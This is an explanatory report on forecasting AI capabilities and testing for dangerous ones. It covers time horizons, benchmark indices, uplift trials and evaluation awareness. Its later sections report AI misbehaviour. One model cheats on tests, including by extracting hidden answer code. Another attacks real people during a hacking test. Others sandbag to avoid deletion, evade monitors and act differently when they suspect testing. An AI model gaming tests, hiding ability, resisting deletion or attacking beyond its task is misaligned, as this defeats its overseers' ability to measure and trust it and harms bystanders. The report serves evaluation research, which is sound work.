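To find the doubling time, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. Its first results, from March 2025, showed that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test set from 170 tasks to 228 and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

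The choice of tasks affects these figures. With the old task list, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new list, which METR thinks is better, cut that by a fifth, even though the models were mostly the same. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

A small change in doubling time makes a large difference to a forecast. The table projects a 16-hour horizon forward one year.

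| Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's trend for 2019 to 2025) | about 52 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | about 110 hours |
| 4 months | 128 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | about 275 hours |

The first figure is a little over a week of full-time work, and the last is nearly seven weeks. Trends fitted only to recent models suggest the faster rates, but they are based on fewer data points.

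### GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons

The measurements have also become less certain as models have improved. METR's January list has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
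| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The model exploited faults in the test or used prohibited methods. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

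METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. This may be too low, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success is worse, because it credits the model for work it did not do. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. Little data then constrains the curve for long tasks, and the top of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

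The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which equals about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. This difference depends entirely on a scoring rule. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

GPT-5.6 Sol also provides a rough test of METR's January trends. Claude Opus 4.5 came out about seven months earlier with a horizon of 5.3 hours. From there, a seven-month doubling time would give GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 11 hours, a 131-day one about 16 and an 89-day one about 28. All three are within the standard interval of 5 to 40 hours, so we cannot tell from this result which trend was right. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate matches the slowest trend, but probably by coincidence, because it was not the leading model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats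 so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Software tasks can hide the same weakness. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. A time horizon measured on tasks that a program can score may therefore be a poor guide to how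 soon AI could direct a research project.

### Epoch's index and the step from 169 to 174

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI assigns a difficulty to each benchmark and an ability to each model, then chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores. Researchers can then compare models that took different tests, and keep measuring progress after the older tests become too easy. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 set at 150 as a reference point.

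Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 169 after its release on 3 September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, reached 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. At the trend rate, the best score would have risen by about 2.6 points in the 67 days between the two releases. It rose by 5 points, which is equivalent to 27 points a year, almost twice the trend.

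Two record scores cannot establish a new trend, because each score is an estimate. Epoch's 95% interval is about 153 to 157 for GPT-5.2 Pro and about 154 to 160 for GPT-5.3 Codex. If the two latest scores are each uncertain by ±2.5 points, with independent errors, the true gain between them could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 8.5 points. That is 8 to 46 points a year, a range that includes the old trend. Epoch also revises old scores, and its tables list Gemini 3 Pro at both 153.1 and 154.0. Companies also release models at irregular intervals, so a record that arrives a month early can look like a change of pace.

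A longer period is more informative. The record rose from 150 in August 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, or about 15 points a year, and then to 174 in November, or about 23 a year. Progress may have accelerated, though both rates would change if the periods were split one model earlier or later.

The record can also speed up because one company overtakes another. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues on the forum LessWrong that the faster trend since 2024 came from a speed-up at OpenAI, which began training reasoning models with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. If this is because Anthropic adopted the same technique later, each company has doubled its pace once, and another doubling won't necessarily follow.

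Three of the four measures Epoch AI examined accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was a benchmark that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The 2024 acceleration may therefore partly reflect gains on the kinds of task that developers were training for.

### OpenAI's loss record

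Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on a benchmark that can run out of hard questions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of the company's code, which OpenAI kept out of training.

A model's loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

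*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which Cotra and Denain (2026) wrote for METR, fits two connected lines to the losses of 13 of these models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and under five and a half months at the new one.

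The sevenfold ratio is less certain than the drop itself. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how it fits the trend. The ratio is also large because the old rate was so low, as it would be for any company that improved after years of little progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart.

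gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up. It had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model that ended this period as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used computing power that it already had. The loss should then fall more slowly once the backlog runs out. If AI-assisted research caused the drop, it could continue or get faster.

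Anthropic's results fit the catch-up explanation fairly well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speed-up is less clear, perhaps because the loss had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies used different data, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

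Measurement problems could explain part of the pattern. OpenAI's sample is small, and Ord has said the shape of the curve could be an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models would look worse than they were, and the curve before 2026 would look too flat. This would exaggerate the ratio but would not explain the drop in 2026.

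In a note of 5 December, METR's researchers also offer a possible explanation for why neither Epoch's index nor METR's similar index bends when the loss does. They suggest that a model's performance depends both on how well it predicts each token and on how well it uses many tokens, for example in a long chain of reasoning. For years, OpenAI improved how well its models used many tokens, while their prediction of each token barely changed. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On Epoch's trend, that 22-point difference is more than a year and a half of progress.

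METR offers this as a hypothesis in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its main research. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some independent support. It estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rises about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. A sevenfold speedup in how fast loss falls therefore doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast.

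### Forecasts that have come due

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for the following June. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that they underestimated progress on two benchmarks and overestimated it on a third. They expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, but it scored 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on the MMLU exam questions, and the result was 67.5%. On a test of how well image models withstand deliberate attempts to fool them, they expected 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%.

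Forecasters in a larger tournament made a similar error. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The institute's 2025 analysis, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reported that the superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise does not prove that a probability was wrong, but both groups also underestimated progress on the benchmarks in the tournament.

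These recent forecasters underestimated progress on tests with clear answers, but predictions of broad milestones have often expected progress too soon. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. It would therefore be a mistake to move today's AGI forecasts earlier by as much as forecasters were off on MATH.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, has held up fairly well so far. It described AI systems speeding up AI research until they surpass people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. However, the scenario's most important predictions are for dates that have not yet arrived, and being ahead of schedule on one measure is limited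 evidence that those predictions will prove correct.

### Current dates and why they differ

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The other views in the table come from METR's notes, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* on Demis Hassabis, and Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil took part. Hassabis and Legg co-founded DeepMind.

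| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |
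| Thomas Kwa of METR, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. A company could automate AI research years before anyone automates the whole economy, particularly if full automation includes physical work. The most comparable forecasts are the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 and Erdil's 20% chance of something similar before 2029. The difference between them is real, but much smaller than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest.

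The main dispute is over whether the recent acceleration will lead to further acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company with more productive researchers will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by 46%. If the company also doubles its computing power, progress is twice as fast.

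People who credit AI with most of the acceleration can expect better models to bring more of it, but if computing power caused half of it, the acceleration will last only as long as companies can keep adding chips. Publishing the evidence that Anthropic withheld might not settle how much each contributed, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of that evidence as open to several plausible interpretations.

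Forecasters also have to decide how far gains on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to tasks that require judgment. A date of 2027 is plausible if reinforcement learning on code and mathematics also teaches models skills such as choosing good research questions, but a date in the 2030s is easier to defend if each of these skills needs its own slow and expensive training. METR's November results favour the second view, but they cover only present models and cannot show how quickly the gap will close.

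Several prominent forecasts have moved earlier together, but the forecasters are reading the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Before the update, even the project author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of AI replacing the best researchers before 2029. Because the forecast moved so far on one line of evidence, it could move back if that evidence turned out to be wrong.

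### From general progress to one dangerous ability

A good forecast of general progress can still miss a dangerous ability. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 on Epoch's index in December 2025. Adding 14 points a year gives about 165 for early September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, so the trend was only about three months behind. But OpenAI could not have used that trend to predict that a model near that level would be rated Critical for hacking. The company had rated the GPT-5.2 models below High.

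Yudkowsky wrote of OpenAI's loss chart that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". This can't be verified, but the published record gives little reason to doubt it. OpenAI matched the mathematical results to a loss of 0.76 after a model had produced them. For losses of 0.68 to 0.70, it forecast "transformative capabilities" but didn't name any, so the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which safeguards to build.

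Suppose that a dangerous ability will appear when the index reaches somewhere between 175 and 185 (an invented range), and that the record is now 174. At 14 points a year, the ability would take between about one month and just over nine months to arrive, and at 27 points a year, between about two weeks and five months. Even if forecasters knew the exact pace, their estimate of the arrival date would span months, because nobody knows at what score the ability will appear.

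METR (2026) describes acceleration in capabilities as a lagging measure, since researchers can observe it only once a model has the abilities. Forecasts of general progress can still help a developer decide how often to test and how early to start building safeguards, but to find out how close a model is to a particular capability threshold, the developer has to measure that capability directly.

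## How dangerous capabilities are tested for and what the tests miss

Dangerous-capability evaluations test models on safer tasks that stand in for harmful ones. High and low scores can both mislead, for different reasons.

### From a feared harm to a verdict

An evaluation begins with a threat model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the threat as a gate at the top of a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular actor could cause a particular harm, and the rungs are what the actor needs to get there, such as expertise, money, materials and access. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs, while a novice has very few. Testers want to know how many are still missing after the model adds some. A model that is dangerous in one person's hands can be nearly useless in another's, so a score means little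 until testers specify the actor.

Testers then choose proxy tasks, which require similar skills without causing the harm. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 for biological threats in November 2026, it had teams of experts use the model on research problems. One problem involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. A model that plans this work well could presumably help with more dangerous viruses too, but a proxy task never exactly matches the dangerous one.

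The next step is elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's full ability. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of 2025 evaluations shows how much developers' efforts vary. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a terminal, a code editor and standard hacking tools for its cyber tests, and for its biology tests it used versions of the model without the usual refusals. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro's research skills with a general-purpose agent program from METR, with minimal adjustments, and left out two tests because they needed internet access. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found no description of any tests for hacking or automated research from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

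A score also needs a comparison, usually with novices, experts or an older model. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, graders estimated that the teams' reports would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic said Mythos 5.2 was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

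Finally, both developers and outside evaluators must use judgment to interpret test results. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have changed the decision. METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR relied on access to the model and information that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

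### Ruling an ability out and showing that it is present

Success on a capability test is stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a well-defended system once, without cheating, has the ability to do so, but a failure could be due to a lack of ability, a poor prompt, a missing tool, bad luck or the model not trying.

To rule out a dangerous ability, testers need easy tasks that any model with the ability could do. For example, a model that cannot explain a standard laboratory technique is unlikely to guide a novice through a whole weapons project. To show that a model has the ability, they need hard tasks, close enough to the harm itself that only a dangerous model could do them.

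A model that passes the easy tasks but fails the hard ones is in Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity". According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on tests that rule an ability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

### Knowledge tests and trials with people

Automated tests of what a model knows and uplift trials with people can give very different impressions of the same danger. Models evidently improve people's ability to write instructions much more than their ability to carry them out. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean a 54% success rate with the model. But a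 153-person trial in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage process.

A trial that finds "no significant effect" may have missed a real one. Suppose researchers divide 153 people evenly between a group with AI and a group without it, and 5% of the group without AI finish the work. The trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 20% with AI, but it would probably miss an increase to 10%, although doubling the rate could matter a great deal for a weapon that kills thousands. The result is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but much weaker evidence about a moderate effect or about models released a year later.

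The Mythos 5.2 exercise had a different weakness, which was the lack of a comparison group working without the model. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. These experts' opinions deserve some weight, but people can be wrong about how they would have managed without a tool they have just used, so a comparison group would have provided better evidence.

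### What a run of failures means

Testers often run a task only ten or thirty times, because long tasks are expensive. If a model has a true success rate of p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of no success in n attempts = (1 − p)^n

A model with a 9.5% success rate would fail 30 times in a row about 5% of the time. So if testers see no success in 30 attempts, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 10%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

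| Attempts, all failures | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) | Chance of missing an ability that works 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

A test of 30 attempts will usually miss an ability that works once in 100 attempts, but a test of 1,000 will almost certainly find it. This matters most when an attacker can keep trying, as is also the case for attacks with many steps.

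The attempts must also be independent, and often they are not. If a tool in the test environment is broken, it may cause all thirty failures, and the calculation will be falsely reassuring. Thirty failures at one task are also weak evidence that the model would fail at a slightly different task, which might be easier for the model.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A company's customers may send a model billions of requests a day, far more than the company can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore tried to predict behavior at that scale from a small sample. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

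A refusal does not reveal how close the model came to answering. The same prompt, sent many times, may produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this rate the prompt's elicitation probability. A few unusual prompts have much higher probabilities than the rest and account for much of the risk.

They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts grows in a fairly regular way as the set gets larger:

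−ln p(n) = c × n^(−k)

Here p(n) is the probability for the worst prompt expected among n prompts, and c and k are constants that researchers fit to the test results. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 prompts works once in 1,000 attempts. On this curve, the worst of 10,000 prompts would work about once in 180 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 50. Testers could use this method to forecast a serious failure without having seen one.

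Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the curve to the ten highest probabilities from 100 to 1,000 prompts, then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the results. Underestimates are the worse error because they make a developer think a model is safer than it is.

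The average error across the settings was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must typically have missed by a factor of thousands. In absolute terms the errors were small, averaging less than two percentage points, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

They also calculated the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt is used once:

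chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 1,000 prompts each have a 0.1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A model can therefore be risky at scale even if no single prompt works reliably.

The method can forecast misbehaviour as well as misuse. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by about five percentage points on average. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from how it would act.

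The main limit is that the small test must use the same kinds of prompt as real use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when attackers adapt to a model's refusals, or when customers find new uses for it. Their largest forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, far short of billions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) develops a more efficient way to estimate the risk from each prompt and applies similar statistics to 7,725 prompts, using 30% of them to forecast the risk from the rest. This makes the approach more practical, but the prompts were paraphrases of just 309 questions, so it was not a hard test of how well the forecasts apply to new situations.

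### The elicitation gap

A model may also fail a test because the testers did not do enough to draw out its abilities. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test reveals and the ability a more determined user could get from the model.

In 2024, researchers at Meta published a set of hacking tests on which the best model scored 0.05 out of 1 at exploiting a common type of memory flaw. About two months later, Google's security researchers reported in *Project Naptime* that the best score on the same tests rose to 1.00 when existing models had a debugger, a tool for browsing code, room to reason and several attempts. On a harder set, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Anyone relying on the first result would have badly underestimated models already on sale.

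More computing power can have a similar effect, and a user needs only money to get it, not technical skill. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of the 32-step simulated corporate network attack described earlier, with a budget of 10 million tokens. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. A 59% increase would bring the average to about 16 steps, the figure that *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) gives for the same model.

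Testers usually have days or weeks with a new model, while a much larger number of users have months. Even competent testers are therefore likely to keep missing capabilities that users later find. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, teams reported significant problems with the software around the model, so the results may understate what it could do with better tools.

Some gap between a model's measured and full capability is tolerable, because an attacker might never find the best method. A test that used unlimited money and the world's best experts would overstate what most criminals could achieve. Testers need to match the effort the attacker in the threat model could plausibly make, then allow for improvement.

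### Safety margins, repeat tests and saturated tests

Developers can allow for improvement with a safety margin, like the buffer in Anthropic's first policy. Suppose that a company considers a model dangerous if it completes 24 of the 32 steps on average, and thinks more computing power could raise scores by 59%. It should then act when a model completes about 15 steps in its own tests. If it also expects models to gain three steps before the next test, it should act at about 12. (The level of 24 is invented.)

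Google's alert thresholds work on this principle. According to the Future of Life Institute, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks in 2025 but did not reach the dangerous level. The alert gave Google time to prepare. The drawback of a wide margin is that the company in the example would have to strengthen its safeguards for a model that completes only half as many steps as a dangerous one.

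Repeat tests can reveal improvements after a model's announcement. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model completed the corporate attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI tested a newer version a month later. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed the attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had completed before, in three of ten.

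Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even if the two versions were equally good at the corporate attack, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time by chance, so the doubling is weak evidence of improvement. The successes on Cooling Tower are much stronger evidence that the ability exists, because a single success would have shown it. The model's name had not changed, so someone relying on an older test might not have known that the assessment was out of date.

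A test stops being useful once it is saturated, meaning that models get nearly everything right. OpenAI has retired two tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model because recent models do too well on them, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on another. A perfect score, such as Astra's on a hacking benchmark, does not show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. When every model scores zero on a test, testers cannot see whether models are getting closer to success.

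When models saturate a test, developers also lose their easiest way to rule out an ability, as Anthropic found in biology. Harder replacements take longer to write and run, often need experts to score them, and contain fewer tasks, so their results are less certain. The tests therefore tend to become less precise as models approach the thresholds.

### When a model recognises a test

The discussion so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, weakens that assumption. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such awareness in only 1–2% of cases, compared with 20.6% for some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation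 awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

On 2 December 2026, AISI reported that in 96% of cases in its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

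Mythos 5.2 may consider that it is being tested without believing it. The 96% figure also does not show that the model can tell tests from real use, because a model that wondered whether it was being tested in every ordinary conversation would score just as high. To find out, AISI would need to know how often Mythos 5.2 wonders this in real use.

Still, the figure is a problem for tests of behaviour, which AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* already described as much harder to design than tests of ability. A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. If it suspects this in nearly every case, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will act when it has no such suspicion.

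Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn reported that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of a test and decreased when they added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that invited cheating and added a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The added sentence reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, from 34% of runs to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

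The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one task. The sentence about measuring behaviour may also have made clear that shortcuts were unwelcome, so some of the drop in cheating could come from the model understanding the task better. However, the earlier model mostly kept cheating when given the same sentence.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model was aware of being tested, and found that this awareness had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of its automated behaviour tests. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic did not report how much these choices changed or whether the changes made the models look better or worse, so readers cannot correct the test results for awareness.

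Bad behaviour in a test counts as evidence even if the model believes its targets are simulated, because a model that is wrong about this can do as much damage as one that means harm. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

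More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognise, but the July incident shows why testers cannot make them fully realistic. They need to keep a model away from the internet while testing its hacking, and the model can take that isolation as a sign that it is being tested.

### What awareness does not show about ability

The 96% result does not show that Mythos 5.2's scores on ability tests are too low. Students usually try harder when they know they are being tested. Awareness of a test would hide a model's ability only if the model also held back, which is called sandbagging. This concern applies to low scores, which developers use to rule an ability out. A high score is hard to dismiss on these grounds, since a model that exploits a software flaw has shown that it can.

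Models can deliberately underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a test in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to protect itself. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to perform badly in tests while evading its monitors, the model did so undetected. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this without being instructed to, but the result means that finding no sandbagging with these monitors is weak evidence that none is happening.

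Testers often look for sandbagging in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. IAPS reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, monitors have less to read when a model can solve harder problems without written working. 凤凰网 reports that Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best.

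Testers have other ways to check for sandbagging. They can compare a model's test score with its performance in everyday work, since a model that writes excellent code for customers but fails a simple programming test is probably underperforming on purpose. They can also examine its internal activity, as Anthropic did for awareness, or train it on correct answers to see whether its score jumps. None of these checks is conclusive. A jump after training, for example, could mean that the model had been underperforming on purpose or that it learned something new. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which suggests that researchers have not settled on one.

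Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists the possibility that this is wrong as a limitation of its case. That position seems right for now, because evidence that a model can sandbag is a good reason to doubt a reassuring low score but not to assume that every model is secretly dangerous.

### Acting on inconclusive evidence

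More than a year before OpenAI's warning about Astra, Anthropic acted on similarly unclear evidence. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft of the model and extra filters to keep it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its model had reached the threshold for these safeguards, as it had been able to do with earlier models. It had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and it called the step precautionary and provisional.

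The argument for acting early is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Safeguards are worth having if

chance of the harm without them × share of it they would prevent × size of the harm > cost of the safeguards

Suppose a model could cause $10 billion of harm, and safeguards costing $50 million would prevent half of it. The safeguards are worth having if the chance of the harm is above 1%, so a developer that waits until it is 95% sure the model is dangerous will have waited much too long.

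But this calculation can justify almost any precaution if someone imagines a large enough disaster. The probability is usually a guess, and the harm from a false alarm is easy to underestimate. Filters meant to block help with weapons also block some legitimate biology. Staff who build a safeguard against an unlikely danger have less time to work on likelier ones. Repeated false alarms also make people less likely to listen to the next warning.

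Mowshowitz argues that a company that waits can keep deciding that nothing important has changed when each model is only modestly better than the last. He is not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch the decisive step in advance. A developer can make a series of small, reasonable judgments and end up well past the level at which it once planned to act. Stating in advance what result would change the decision would help, even if the company later had good reason to revise that standard.

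The *International AI Safety Report* calls the wider version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early, weak evidence may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, the danger may arrive first. The dilemma is harder for AI than for most technologies because better models arrive before careful studies finish, as Anthropic found with its own laboratory trial.

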